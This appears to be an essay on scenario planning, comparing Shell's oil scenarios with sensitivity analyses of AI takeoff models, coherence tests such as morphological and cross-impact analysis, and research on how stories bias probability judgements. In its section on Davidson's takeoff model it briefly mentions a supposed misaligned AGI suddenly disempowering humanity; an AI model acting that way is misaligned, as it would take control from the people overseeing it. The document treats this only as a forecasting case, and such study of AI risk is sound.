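In *Scenario Planning* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1995), the management scholar Paul Schoemaker accepted that changing one variable while holding the others constant makes sense if the change is small. A slight rise in interest rates may leave the rest of the economy much as it was. But after a very large rise, governments, banks and households all behave differently, so an analysis that holds everything else constant describes something that could not happen. A scenario therefore changes several variables together. Schoemaker added that it can include things nobody has formally modeled, such as new regulations or inventions.

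Wack held a similar view. Thomas Chermack and Laura Coons, who studied Wack's papers, report that he did not count changing a single variable, such as market demand, as scenario planning. They explain, according to Futurescreening (2015), that a single variable never changes alone in the real world.

Wack's early work at Shell's French subsidiary shows that moving two variables may not help much either. France's rules on oil favoured national companies and limited Shell's share of the market, but membership of the European Community might force the country to liberalise. Nobody knew how much natural gas, oil's main competitor, would be available. In 1970 Wack's team combined the two uncertainties in a grid:

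| | Oil rules liberalised | Oil rules unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Much natural gas** | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
| **Little natural gas** | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |

The grid covered the possibilities but was of little use for making decisions. Wack recalls that it led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". Presumably Shell would expand if gas was scarce and the market opened, and hold back if gas was plentiful and the market stayed closed, which its managers could have worked out without a grid. The grid did not help them judge which way France would go or find a policy that would suit more than one of the four boxes. Wack called such scenarios "first-generation". He thought they were a useful step towards better questions, but that planners should not stop there.

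Shell's first scenarios for the whole group, in 1971, were more elaborate, but top managers could not use them either. One continued existing trends. In another, producer governments tripled their tax take; in a third, the world economy grew half as fast; and in a fourth, coal and nuclear power displaced oil. In these scenarios, one change did lead to others. For example, higher taxes slowed growth and reduced demand for oil, and slow growth kept prices down. Wack considered each scenario internally consistent.

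Shell's managers were used to uncertainty. They regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, where they could use geological theory and compare a site with similar rock elsewhere. The 1971 scenarios gave them no comparable way to judge what oil producers would do. Schoemaker is right that a scenario should move several variables together, but that isn't enough, because the 1971 scenarios did so and still failed.

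Wack looked more closely at the oil producers and found that no major exporter had both large reserves and a large capacity to spend the revenue at home. Saudi Arabia would have been pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985 if it had followed an oil company's logic, but its government would then have earned more than it could usefully spend. Wack concluded that for some years a higher price would give the main exporters a reason to produce less oil, whereas producers of most commodities respond to higher prices by producing more.

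Suppose an analyst at the time had a model in which higher prices always brought more oil to market. The analyst could have varied the price, growth and tax rates together thousands of times without discovering that this assumption was wrong, because every run would have relied on it. Correcting the model required an argument about governments' interests.

Shell still used sensitivity tests, using scenarios as the inputs to test strategies. In late 1972 it asked its main refining and marketing companies to evaluate their strategies against two scenarios of disrupted supply. Another scenario, in which the world muddled through, served as a "sensitivity check". Wack admits that his team could not rationally justify this scenario and included it because the worst does not always happen.

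### A takeoff model with one main input

The same limits appear in a very simple model of AI takeoff. Let *I* be all the research done so far on AI software and *A* the capability of that software, and suppose that

*A* = *I*^*r*.

The input *r* measures how well research pays off. If *r* is 1.2, twice as much accumulated research makes AI 2.3 times as capable, and if *r* is 0.8, only 1.7 times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that research accumulates at a rate equal to AI's capability:

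d*I*/d*t* = *A*.

For *A* to double, *I* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, AI is twice as capable and does research twice as fast, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long. When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

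| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 38 months | 50 months |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 52 months | 89 months |
| 1 | the same | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 71 months | 173 months |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 148 months | 983 months |

At *r* = 1.2, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 6 / (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months. No real system becomes infinitely capable, so the equation must stop applying before then. At *r* = 0.8, the tenth doubling alone takes about 28.5 months.

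Varying *r* is well worth doing because it reveals a threshold at 1, above which progress keeps speeding up and below which it keeps slowing down. The threshold is hard to see at first, since ten doublings take 52 months on one side of it and 71 on the other, but after 20 doublings the gap is seven years. *Quickly, There's No Time* makes the general point that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can lead to dramatically different dates. Changing the length of the first doubling from six months to 12 doubles all the times in the table but doesn't affect whether progress speeds up or slows down.

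But no value of *r* can represent a government seizing the laboratories in month 20. A seizure might halt research or speed it up by pooling rival companies' chips. Either would break the link between AI's capability and the pace of research.

A chip shortage would also end the explosive growth, even with the same payoff from research. Suppose that experiments need chips and a blockade of Taiwan holds their supply constant, so that research continues only at its present speed however capable AI becomes. Each doubling still needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but AI no longer speeds up that research. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling then takes 78% longer than the one before, instead of 11% less time.

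A secret lead might not change the equation, because *A* is not assigned to any particular company. The same curve could describe one company that hides its best system or five companies that publish everything. The difference between these two situations could matter more to a government deciding whether to inspect laboratories than the difference between *r* = 1.05 and *r* = 1.2.

### How two larger models respond

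In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a much fuller model of takeoff. The *Takeoff speeds report* mainly measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. In the model, companies spend more on computing power while research improves hardware and algorithms, and AI does a growing share of that research. The research institute Epoch AI wrote the code. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, describes a website where anyone can change the inputs and see how the results change.

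The results vary widely with the inputs. *Monte Carlo analysis*, which draws the inputs from ranges Davidson considered reasonable, gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years, but a tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years and another tenth take more than 12.5. The median date for AGI is 2043. A tenth of the runs reach it by early 2029, and at least a tenth do not reach it before 2100.

Newer data moved the dates further. With Davidson's preferred inputs, the model originally predicted AGI in about 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and updating the model for this gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

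Other features of Davidson's model come from its structure. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson explains that AI capabilities in this framework increase continuously with more training and better algorithms. Changing the inputs can make the increase very steep, but a sudden jump caused by neither training nor algorithms would need a different model. Davidson also warns that the results on economic growth leave out various possible delays, and describes in words an extreme case in which regulations prevent AI from having almost any economic effect until a misaligned AGI suddenly disempowers humanity. This description is a very short scenario, which Davidson needed because the model could not produce that outcome.

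The AI Futures Project published a model in December 2025. Its first stage estimates when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, mainly by extrapolating METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The next stages follow AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

To see how fast takeoff might be, the forecasters asked what would happen after full automation if only research taste improved. As in the toy model, the ratio of each doubling time to the last is 2^(1/*r* − 1). In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes about 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.79, but in 38% of runs the doublings get shorter. The group's earlier model for *AI 2027* used values of 1.56 and 2.77 for *r*. With those values and a first doubling of six months, the toy model would fit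 infinitely many doublings into 27 and 17 months, respectively. In eight months, the group had moved from values of *r* above 1 to a median below 1. The comparison is rough, because the newer model also includes growing computing power, which speeds up takeoff.

Kokotajlo ran a sensitivity analysis by changing one assumption about METR's trend. He had assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks would come more easily than the last, which gave full automation of coding in 2029. Assuming a steady exponential trend instead, with his other inputs unchanged, moved the date to 2034. If he also assumed that tasks would keep doubling in length every four months, as they recently had, the date became 2030. But he doubted that he should have left the other inputs unchanged, because a different trend implied a different view of what the task lengths meant, and so perhaps a different length at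 which AI could replace programmers. Wack had made the same complaint, that variables never move alone.

Changes to the equations mattered at least as much as changes to the inputs. With median inputs, the *AI 2027* model gave January 2027 as the date for a superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The forecasters attribute about two of the five years to new estimates of the inputs, and the other three to changes in how they modelled AI's help with research and the need for computing power to run experiments. They had not noticed that the old model assumed improvements in software efficiency do not get harder to find, so it had no input for this that anyone could have varied. Kokotajlo wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more, at that stage, than evidence about the inputs.

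The forecasters also adjusted the results by hand. Eli Lifland moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, largely to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He raised his estimate of the chance of a takeoff within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's effects on chip-making and the wider economy.

In November 2026, after the METR assessment had implied a pace that was very unlikely under the model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs that matched it. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match an estimate for May 2026. Filtering the runs this way shows which inputs would fit the evidence if the model's equations are right, but the equations may be wrong. The forecasters considered both explanations and could not reach a strong conclusion.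 Sarma and colleagues recommend transparent sensitivity analyses for influential AI models, along with attempts to break their core assumptions. The November episode suggests that trying to break the assumptions is at least as important as the sensitivity analysis.

### Whether a rich enough model could replace scenarios

An obvious reply is to add the missing pieces to the model. It could include chip supply and political intervention as correlated inputs, so that a war that cuts off chips also makes a government takeover more likely. A Monte Carlo analysis would then vary all the inputs together, and it is unclear what a scenario planner could still object to.

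Correlations make the runs more realistic, but someone has to choose them. The AI Futures Project assumed that if coding ability improves quickly, research taste probably does too. Partly for this reason, takeoffs that start early in its runs tend to be fast. Of all its runs, 17% accelerate as strongly as the *AI 2027* model did, compared with 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo was not sure that this was right, because if AGI comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then, which could make takeoff extremely fast. Davidson noted that, for a given amount of training needed to reach AGI, a faster takeoff means that AGI comes later, because the systems before it do less to speed up research. Whether a planner with little time before AGI should also expect little time afterwards depends on which account is right, and that can't be determined by drawing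 more samples.

Robust decision making, a method developed largely at RAND by Robert Lempert and others, is the strongest case against a sharp distinction between scenarios and sensitivity analyses. Its users start with a proposed strategy and run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations of inputs, without first agreeing on how likely each combination is. They mark the runs in which the strategy fails, then use an algorithm to find a simple description of the conditions under which it fails, such as high demand together with low rainfall. They call this step scenario discovery and treat the description as a scenario.

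Lempert and David Groves used the method on a water plan for part of Southern California. The plan became very expensive mainly when three things happened together: rainfall declined sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. None of the three was surprising, but the search showed that the agency needed to worry about the combination.

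The toy takeoff model is simple enough to search in the same way. Suppose a government needs 36 months to set up an inspectorate for AI laboratories, and its plan fails if AI software becomes about a thousand times as capable (ten doublings) before then. If *r* varies evenly from 0.8 to 1.6 and the length of the first doubling from three to 12 months, the plan fails in about 30% of the combinations. About four fifths of the failures have an *r* above 1.1 and a first doubling of less than seven months, and the plan fails in 87% of the combinations within those limits.

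A planner could reasonably call this a scenario of strong feedback and a quick start. It improves on Wack's French grid because the search selected these ranges by their effect on a particular plan, whereas the grid started from merely obvious uncertainties. It also shows that sensitivity analysis can vary several variables at once.

The search has found only a set of numbers, so the planner still has to explain how the world could arrive at them. The first doubling might be quick because one company has a secret method, in which case inspectors should look for that company, or because every company has the same published method, in which case the inspectors would need far more staff. The same numbers represent both cases in the model, and the plan fails in both.

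The search also covers only the inputs that somebody has thought to include. Analysts who think of a government seizure can add it, and a computer can then combine it with every value of *r* more thoroughly than any writer could. But they first need to decide why the government acts, whether it halts the research or takes it over, and what rival countries do in response. Analysts can answer these questions by writing a scenario, and the answers determine which equations they have to change.

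## What makes a scenario coherent, and how coherence is tested

A critic can check whether a scenario is coherent, meaning that its events, causes and choices can all fit together, even though nobody can score it like a forecast. Coherence has three separate requirements, and a scenario can meet one and fail the others.

First, a scenario's statements must not contradict one another. If only one company has AGI throughout 2029, a rival cannot be selling AGI in June of that year. Second, each event needs a sufficient cause. If AI software becomes a thousand times as capable in a month, the writer has to supply something that could cause this, such as a new training method. Third, each actor's behavior must fit its interests and knowledge. A government in a race with China would not publish its best model without a reason, and it cannot respond in March to a breakthrough that a company hides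 until July. Writers can easily give actors knowledge they shouldn't have, because the writers themselves know the whole plot.

A test of coherence should not require a cause for every event. History contains a good deal of luck, and a scenario can reasonably begin with an accident or a theft that nobody could have foreseen. It becomes less credible if each later event also depends on luck.

### Shell's three miracles

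By 1972 Shell's planners expected a disruption of the oil supply, but most managers still expected to find more oil, build refineries, order tankers and expand. The planners therefore wrote a scenario showing what would have to happen for the managers to be right. It had a very high supply of oil, and Wack and his team called it the "three-miracles" scenario.

The first miracle was in exploration. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of finding the reserves needed for 1985 in each oil province, but only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces. If the outcomes were independent, the chance for three provinces would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, and for five it would be about 0.2%. The scenario also needed 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa and 6 million from Alaska and Canada.

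The second miracle was political. All the major producers would have to run down their reserves as their customers wished. Countries that could not usefully spend the revenue would have to put it in the bank, where inflation would erode it, instead of leaving the oil in the ground. Wack thought that expecting this meant projecting the consuming countries' values onto the producers.

The third was a run of years without accidents. Producers with spare capacity had made up the shortfall in earlier crises, but in this scenario every well was already needed to meet ordinary demand. The scenario therefore held only if there were no wars in the region, no natural disasters and no unexpected peaks in consumption.

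The scenario's figures add up, and it would have passed a computer check for contradictions. It fails because nothing in it explains the discoveries or the long run of luck, and because the producers act against their own interests.

Shell's planners tested motives by working out what each producer would want. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, so they concluded that Iran would stop trying to expand production and try to raise prices instead. Wack remarks that he and his colleagues would have done the same in Iran's position.

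Reasoning from actors' interests can go too far, because those interests are a better guide to what actors will attempt than to what will happen. In another of the 1972 scenarios, ten years of low economic growth kept supply and demand in balance. The planners judged it implausible, partly because they expected governments to pursue growth at all costs. Governments did want growth, but after 1973 many of them failed to achieve it.

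The three miracles helped convince top managers, who decided to use scenarios more widely and to informally warn the governments of the main oil-importing countries. The effect was weaker lower down in the company, where Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the scenarios.

### Striking out what cannot coexist

Shell's planners relied on their own judgement to test their scenarios. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed a more systematic method, morphological analysis. Analysts list the parameters that matter, give each a few possible values, and treat every combination as a possible future. Ten parameters with five values each give 9,765,625 (5¹⁰) combinations.

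Ten parameters with five values each produce 9,765,625 combinations, too many for anyone to read, so analysts check pairs of values instead. If two values cannot coexist, analysts can discard every combination that contains both. The ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 judgements. At a minute each, these would take about 19 hours, whereas checking every full combination would take more than 18 years without a break. Ruling out a single pair of values removes 390,625 combinations, or 4% of the total.

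Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, distinguishes three reasons for striking out a pair:

- The values contradict each other. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, "only largest cities" was incompatible with giving everyone in the country shelter of the same quality.
- Experience suggests that they cannot occur together. A Japanese study of disaster planning ruled out preventing earthquakes, since nobody yet knows how.
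- The combination is undesirable. Swedish fire chiefs could have supplied every rescue service with specialised equipment, but thought it bad policy to do so without training.

The last reason makes sense when someone is choosing a policy. But in a scenario about what might happen, it would remove the bad outcomes that planners need to consider. Ritchey warns analysts to keep such judgements separate from claims about what is possible.

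According to Ritchey, between 1% and 10% of the combinations usually survive. With ten parameters of five values each, that would leave about 98,000 to 977,000 combinations. Someone then has to group these or pick a few, and coherence does not indicate which to pick.

A small AI grid shows how the check works. Suppose that takeoff is either fast (less than a year) or slow (more than a decade). Either one developer leads, meaning that nobody else has a comparable model for at least a year, or several are level. Governments or companies control the leading developers. The leaders either publish the weights of their best models, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, or keep them secret. That makes 16 combinations and 24 pairs. Most of the pairs are unproblematic, but three need discussion:

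| Pair | Problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One leader, open weights | Contradiction: rivals could download a comparable model the same day | Strike out |
| Government control, open weights | Motive: a government that took over for security reasons would be arming its rivals | Strike out |
| Fast takeoff, several leaders | Cause: a developer with a lead of a few weeks might pull far ahead | Doubtful |

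Ruling out the first two pairs leaves ten combinations, and ruling out the doubtful one as well leaves seven. Ruling out the doubtful pair also excludes every future that combines a fast takeoff with open weights, although nobody has judged that pair, because open weights need several leaders and a fast takeoff would now allow only one. A security planner may care about that future more than any other, and it would be excluded because of a guess about how quickly a small lead grows. Several developers might well stay level during a fast takeoff if they all learned the crucial method at the same time.

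Even the contradiction depends on how "leader" is defined. If it meant the developer best able to build the *next* model, a company could publish its current one and keep its lead. Ritchey calls the pairwise check a "garbage detector" because the first attempt usually shows that some concepts are too vague to compare.

Some analysts grade the pairs. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of civilisation's distant future, rated each pair from 0 (not consistent) to 3 (highly consistent) and kept only those that scored 2 or 3. Anthropic's model Claude supplied arguments about each pair, and the researchers decided the scores.

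### Scoring how one development affects another

A pairwise check tests only whether two things can coexist, not whether one would cause or prevent the other. A combination can therefore pass even if the forces in it would soon make it unstable.

Cross-impact balance analysis adds this information. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed the method at the University of Stuttgart and published it in 2006. It builds on an older family of techniques that *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) traces to Gordon and Hayward in 1968. Analysts list the main variables and their possible states, then score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits every other, as the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains. The scores commonly run from −3 to +3. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, also at Stuttgart, takes the scores from experts, stakeholders or published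 research.

To test a scenario, the analyst takes one variable at a time and adds up the influence of all the others on each of that variable's possible states. The scenario is consistent if, for every variable, the assumed state has the highest total or ties for it.

Consider a fast takeoff at one leading company that keeps its weights secret and stays out of government hands. This combination passes the pairwise check. Its assumption about control might receive these illustrative scores:

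| Influence | Government takes control | Company stays in control |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | +2 | −2 |
| One leader | +1 | −1 |
| Closed weights | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **+3** | **−3** |

The scenario assumes company control, but its other conditions favour a government takeover, so it fails the coherence test. The writer can change the ending or explain why the government does nothing. Perhaps officials don't know how far ahead the company is, so the takeoff and the company's lead would not influence them. Every score would then be zero, and company control would pass because it ties with a takeover. But the writer would have to show how the company kept its lead secret.

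Unlike a pairwise check, the scores also show which way an influence runs. A fast takeoff may encourage a government to step in, and government intervention may slow the takeoff. The method can include both effects, but it adds the influences together. If a government would act only when takeoff is fast *and* a single company leads, separate scores for the two conditions won't capture that.

### How one think tank arrived at five AI scenarios

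The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used morphological analysis to write scenarios for policymakers. It began with 25 parameters that could change important decisions and cut them to nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. It dropped job losses because they mostly follow from what AI can do, and a sudden takeoff because it mainly makes misalignment more likely.

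Each of the nine parameters was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times as fast, or whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, have agreed to restrict the most powerful models. Nine such questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team then struck out pairs and triplets that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four exclusions:

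- It left out futures in which AI cannot speed up research and nobody can reliably align very capable systems, because alignment matters less there.
- It left out futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse. The team considered these plausible, but less relevant to policy.
- It ruled out an all-out US–China race without automated AI research, on the grounds that AI would not become a high enough national priority.
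- It ruled out a clear front-runner combined with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement.

Only the last comes close to a contradiction, and only under one of the centre's two definitions of a narrow American lead. The centre's list of parameters defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow American lead as less than a year, so an American front-runner would be too far ahead for the lead to count as narrow. But in explaining the exclusion, the centre describes the narrow lead as *at least* a year, in which case an American front-runner would satisfy both conditions.

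Excluding an early arms race rests on a doubtful judgement about governments' motives. Governments could start racing well before AI automates research, because they *expect* that it will. Leaving out the race might then hide the period when diplomacy has the best chance of success.

Together, the four exclusions would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Most of the further reduction, from 210 to ten main narratives, must have come from other judgements and from grouping similar futures. In each case, the team asked whether changing a parameter would alter the policy implications or only the details. Some narratives diverged only later, so the team gave them a common opening and separate endings.

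Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some of the experts suggested that the rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a long stand-off. The final version includes both endings. Both follow from the same yes-or-no answers, so checking those answers in pairs would not have revealed the second ending. Finding it required people who could imagine what each government would want to do next.

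Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published the result in *Advanced AI* as five scenarios meant to inform policy: a plateau, dominance by big AI companies, diplomacy, an arms race and a takeoff. They considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided not to.

### Expert ratings in place of pairwise judgements

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, started from a much larger grid. It had 14 dimensions, including takeoff speed, the leading region and the strength of international governance, with 47 possible conditions and 15,116,544 combinations. They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online forums to rate the conditions, and received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. Respondents ranged from experts to people with a basic knowledge of the field, and their ratings varied widely.

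Respondents rated each condition separately. To score a pair, the researchers took the average. AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. An algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers built a future around each:

- *Balancing Act*, a slow takeoff with capabilities widely spread
- *Accelerating Change*, a moderate takeoff with several centres of power
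- *Shadow Intelligent Networks*, in which advanced AI emerges from many connected agents
- *Emergence*, a fast takeoff under central control in a non-Western country

Averaging the likelihood ratings of two conditions cannot show whether they are compatible. An arms race scored 0.67 and strong international governance 0.43. Their average is 0.55, higher than the average for AGI with a competitive takeoff, even though strong governance would presumably restrain an arms race. The average is also not the probability that both conditions will occur, which cannot exceed the probability of the less likely one. The ratings themselves were not probabilities, because the three possible timelines cover every date but their scores of 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43 add up to 1.51 rather than 1.

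Kilian and colleagues removed pairs they considered redundant or inconsistent, but their example is a condition paired with itself. Forty-seven conditions form only 1,081 different pairs, so the 1,120 pairs must include some duplicates, and it is unclear how many inconsistent pairs were removed. They also calculated correlations between the ratings. For example, a fast takeoff had a strong negative correlation with a timeline of more than 40 years. This probably reflects which opinions people tend to hold together more than which events tend to occur together.

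Convergence Analysis credits the study with using relationships between parameters to tell plausible combinations from implausible ones, but warns that the study's scenarios are only as predictive as the expert forecasts behind them. The warning is fair, but the praise seems too generous, because the respondents never judged whether any two conditions could coexist. The four scenarios may still be useful as a summary of what people in the field were thinking about in 2022. The researchers meant to map a range of futures rather than predict one.

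### What coherence cannot establish

Testing a scenario for coherence can rule it out but can't show that it is likely. Ten combinations in the small AI grid passed the test, for example, and at most one of them can come true. Readers often forget this because a coherent story feels probable. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, finds that AI risk scenario writing has become more sophisticated, but that there are few methods for assigning probabilities to the scenarios or comparing their importance.

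Ruling a scenario out can also be a mistake, because people judge what can coexist by their current beliefs about causes. An oil analyst filling in a grid in 1970 might well have ruled out the combination of high prices and restricted Gulf output, which Shell needed to prepare for.

Ritchey observes that models of the long-term future often rule out very little, because it is hard to be confident that anything is impossible so far ahead. This probably applies to AI over shorter periods too, so a grid of AI futures that rules out 99% of its combinations deserves some suspicion. His later overview, *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), advises analysts to stay open to combinations that at first seem implausible or "just plain weird".

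Analysts can keep a doubtful pair and flag it as a "wild card", a label Ritchey suggests for things that new technology might make possible. He also tells them to write down the reason for each judgement as they make it. For example, a planner might rule out a fast takeoff with several leaders because "a small lead grows quickly". If rival laboratories then keep matching one another's advances within weeks, someone can find that entry and restore the scenarios it excluded.

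## What scenarios do to people's judgement

Advocates of scenarios usually argue that they get people to consider futures they would otherwise ignore, without requiring anyone to estimate how likely those futures are. Psychologists have tested both parts of this claim, mostly on students and sometimes on professionals. Their experiments give good reason to think that a coherent story makes the events in it seem more likely, partly because of the causes and motives that make it coherent.

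### The conjunction fallacy

In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known experiments on how scenarios affect judgement. They told 142 undergraduates about Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

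Rewording the question helped only a little. When the researchers changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the second as more likely. When the researchers asked people which option they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the worse bet. Even among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake.

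A motive, like a personality, can make a more specific event seem more likely. Students ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman with a smuggling conviction by how likely they were. For half of them, the list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees". The other half read that he had done so "to prevent him from talking to the police", and they ranked the killing as more likely, even though the first version also covered killings for any other reason. A critic checking a scenario for coherence would prefer the second version, because it explains why he killed the employee.

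The experiment closest to scenario planning took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

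No single forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Reading about Poland may also have corrected an estimate that was too low. Perhaps the group that gave 0.14% had not thought of an invasion, and would have raised their estimates if someone had mentioned it. Tversky and Kahneman found a smaller gap when they asked about a 30% fall in American oil consumption. The estimates were 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The researchers suggested that people think of high prices anyway when they imagine such a fall.

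But a reminder can't explain the mistakes people make when they can see both options. In another study, 58% of 115 students thought that a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers instead asked about two unrelated men, one who had had a heart attack and one who was over 55, the figure fell to 29%. The causal link between age and heart attacks seems to have made the combination feel likely.

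### Twelve likely steps

This tendency can have a large effect when a scenario is long. Suppose a story has 12 steps, each with an 85% chance if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.85¹², or about 14%. At 95% a step it would be 54%, and at 80% it would be 7%. For the whole story to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 94%.

Comparing the story with its alternatives one at a time doesn't correct the impression. The chance that the story first fails at step one is 15%, at step two about 13%, and at step 12 only 2.5%. The full story is more likely than 11 of the 12 ways it could first fail, even though failure overall is six times as likely as success. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who judge probability by telling stories tend to favour an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over one that can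 happen in many ways, each unlikely, such as the plan failing.

Multiplying the 85% figures is valid only if each one is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If someone gives each of the 12 events an 85% chance on its own, the chance of all of them could be as high as 85%, because one underlying cause, such as rapid progress in AI research, might produce them all. The objection that *AI 2027* strings plausible steps into an implausible whole therefore depends on how closely the steps are linked.

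### When scenarios widen or narrow people's ranges

Overconfident people often give ranges that are too narrow. A manager might be nearly certain, for example, that next year's market share will fall between 20% and 22%. If scenarios help people consider more possible outcomes, people should give wider ranges after using them.

In Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), MBA students chose strategic issues that mattered to them and gave ranges for quantities such as profit margin or market share. They widened their ranges after working with scenarios. Schoemaker concluded that scenarios use one set of biases to counteract another. In his account, the conjunction fallacy makes an unfamiliar future feel more likely than it should, which offsets people's overconfidence in the future they expect.

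Thinking about extreme outcomes does not always widen people's ranges. In his 1995 MIT Sloan Management Review article, Schoemaker noted that people asked to think of reasons for such outcomes may narrow their ranges because they do not believe the reasons. An unconvincing story about an extreme future may leave someone more confident that it won't happen. For instance, someone who already doubts that AI could be dangerous might doubt it more after reading a far-fetched account of a machine takeover.

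Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found nearly the opposite of Schoemaker's main result. They gave 186 people one scenario, two or none, and asked them to forecast things such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. People who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not make people less confident than reading one.

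The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, so some of the widening Schoemaker found might have happened without the scenarios. Schoemaker's students also knew more about their subjects. And the studies measured different things. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished how confident people said they were from how uncertain their forecasts were, since a reader can feel surer of a forecast and still give a wide range. They found that the number and type of scenarios did affect the uncertainty.

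Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, noticed another pattern in the earlier research. Considering several scenarios lowered people's confidence in the three studies where they made up the scenarios themselves, and raised it in the two where the researchers supplied them. Five studies are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern should worry anyone who publishes scenarios, because reading them may make people more confident.

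People may disregard a pessimistic scenario even when they wrote it themselves. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 81 students to describe how they would finish an assignment due within three weeks. Some wrote a best case, some a worst case and some a realistic account. The realistic accounts resembled the best cases, and the type of account made no significant difference to when students expected to finish. None expected to miss the deadline, but 20% did. The students who wrote worst cases considered them implausible and seem to have ignored them. In a later experiment, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting when someone else would finish. This suggests that an AI company's staff may be poor judges of a scenario in which their own project goes wrong, even if they wrote the scenario themselves.

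Showing people extreme scenarios can also distort their forecasts. *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* reports an experiment in which people forecast demand for a product and decided how much to make. Those who received best-case and worst-case scenarios as well as past sales made worse forecasts and worse production decisions than those who saw only the sales. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index on the assumption that a given scenario came true. Those who had also seen an opposite scenario gave more extreme forecasts. This is a mistake, because a gloomy scenario gives no information about how high sales would be in a cheerful one. A planner who reads about fast and slow takeoffs side by side may similarly imagine the fast one as faster, and the slow one as slower,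 than the texts warrant.

Making people consider every possible outcome does not seem to help much either. Hu and Simmons (2019) ran ten studies in which people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Asking people to rate the likelihood of all the outcomes usually increased their overconfidence, apparently because the exercise reinforced what they already believed. Hu and Simmons had expected it to reduce overconfidence.

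### Probabilities that add up to more than one

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported that scenario exercises could inflate the probabilities political experts gave to competing outcomes so much that they added up to more than one. If only one of the outcomes can happen, their probabilities should total no more than one.

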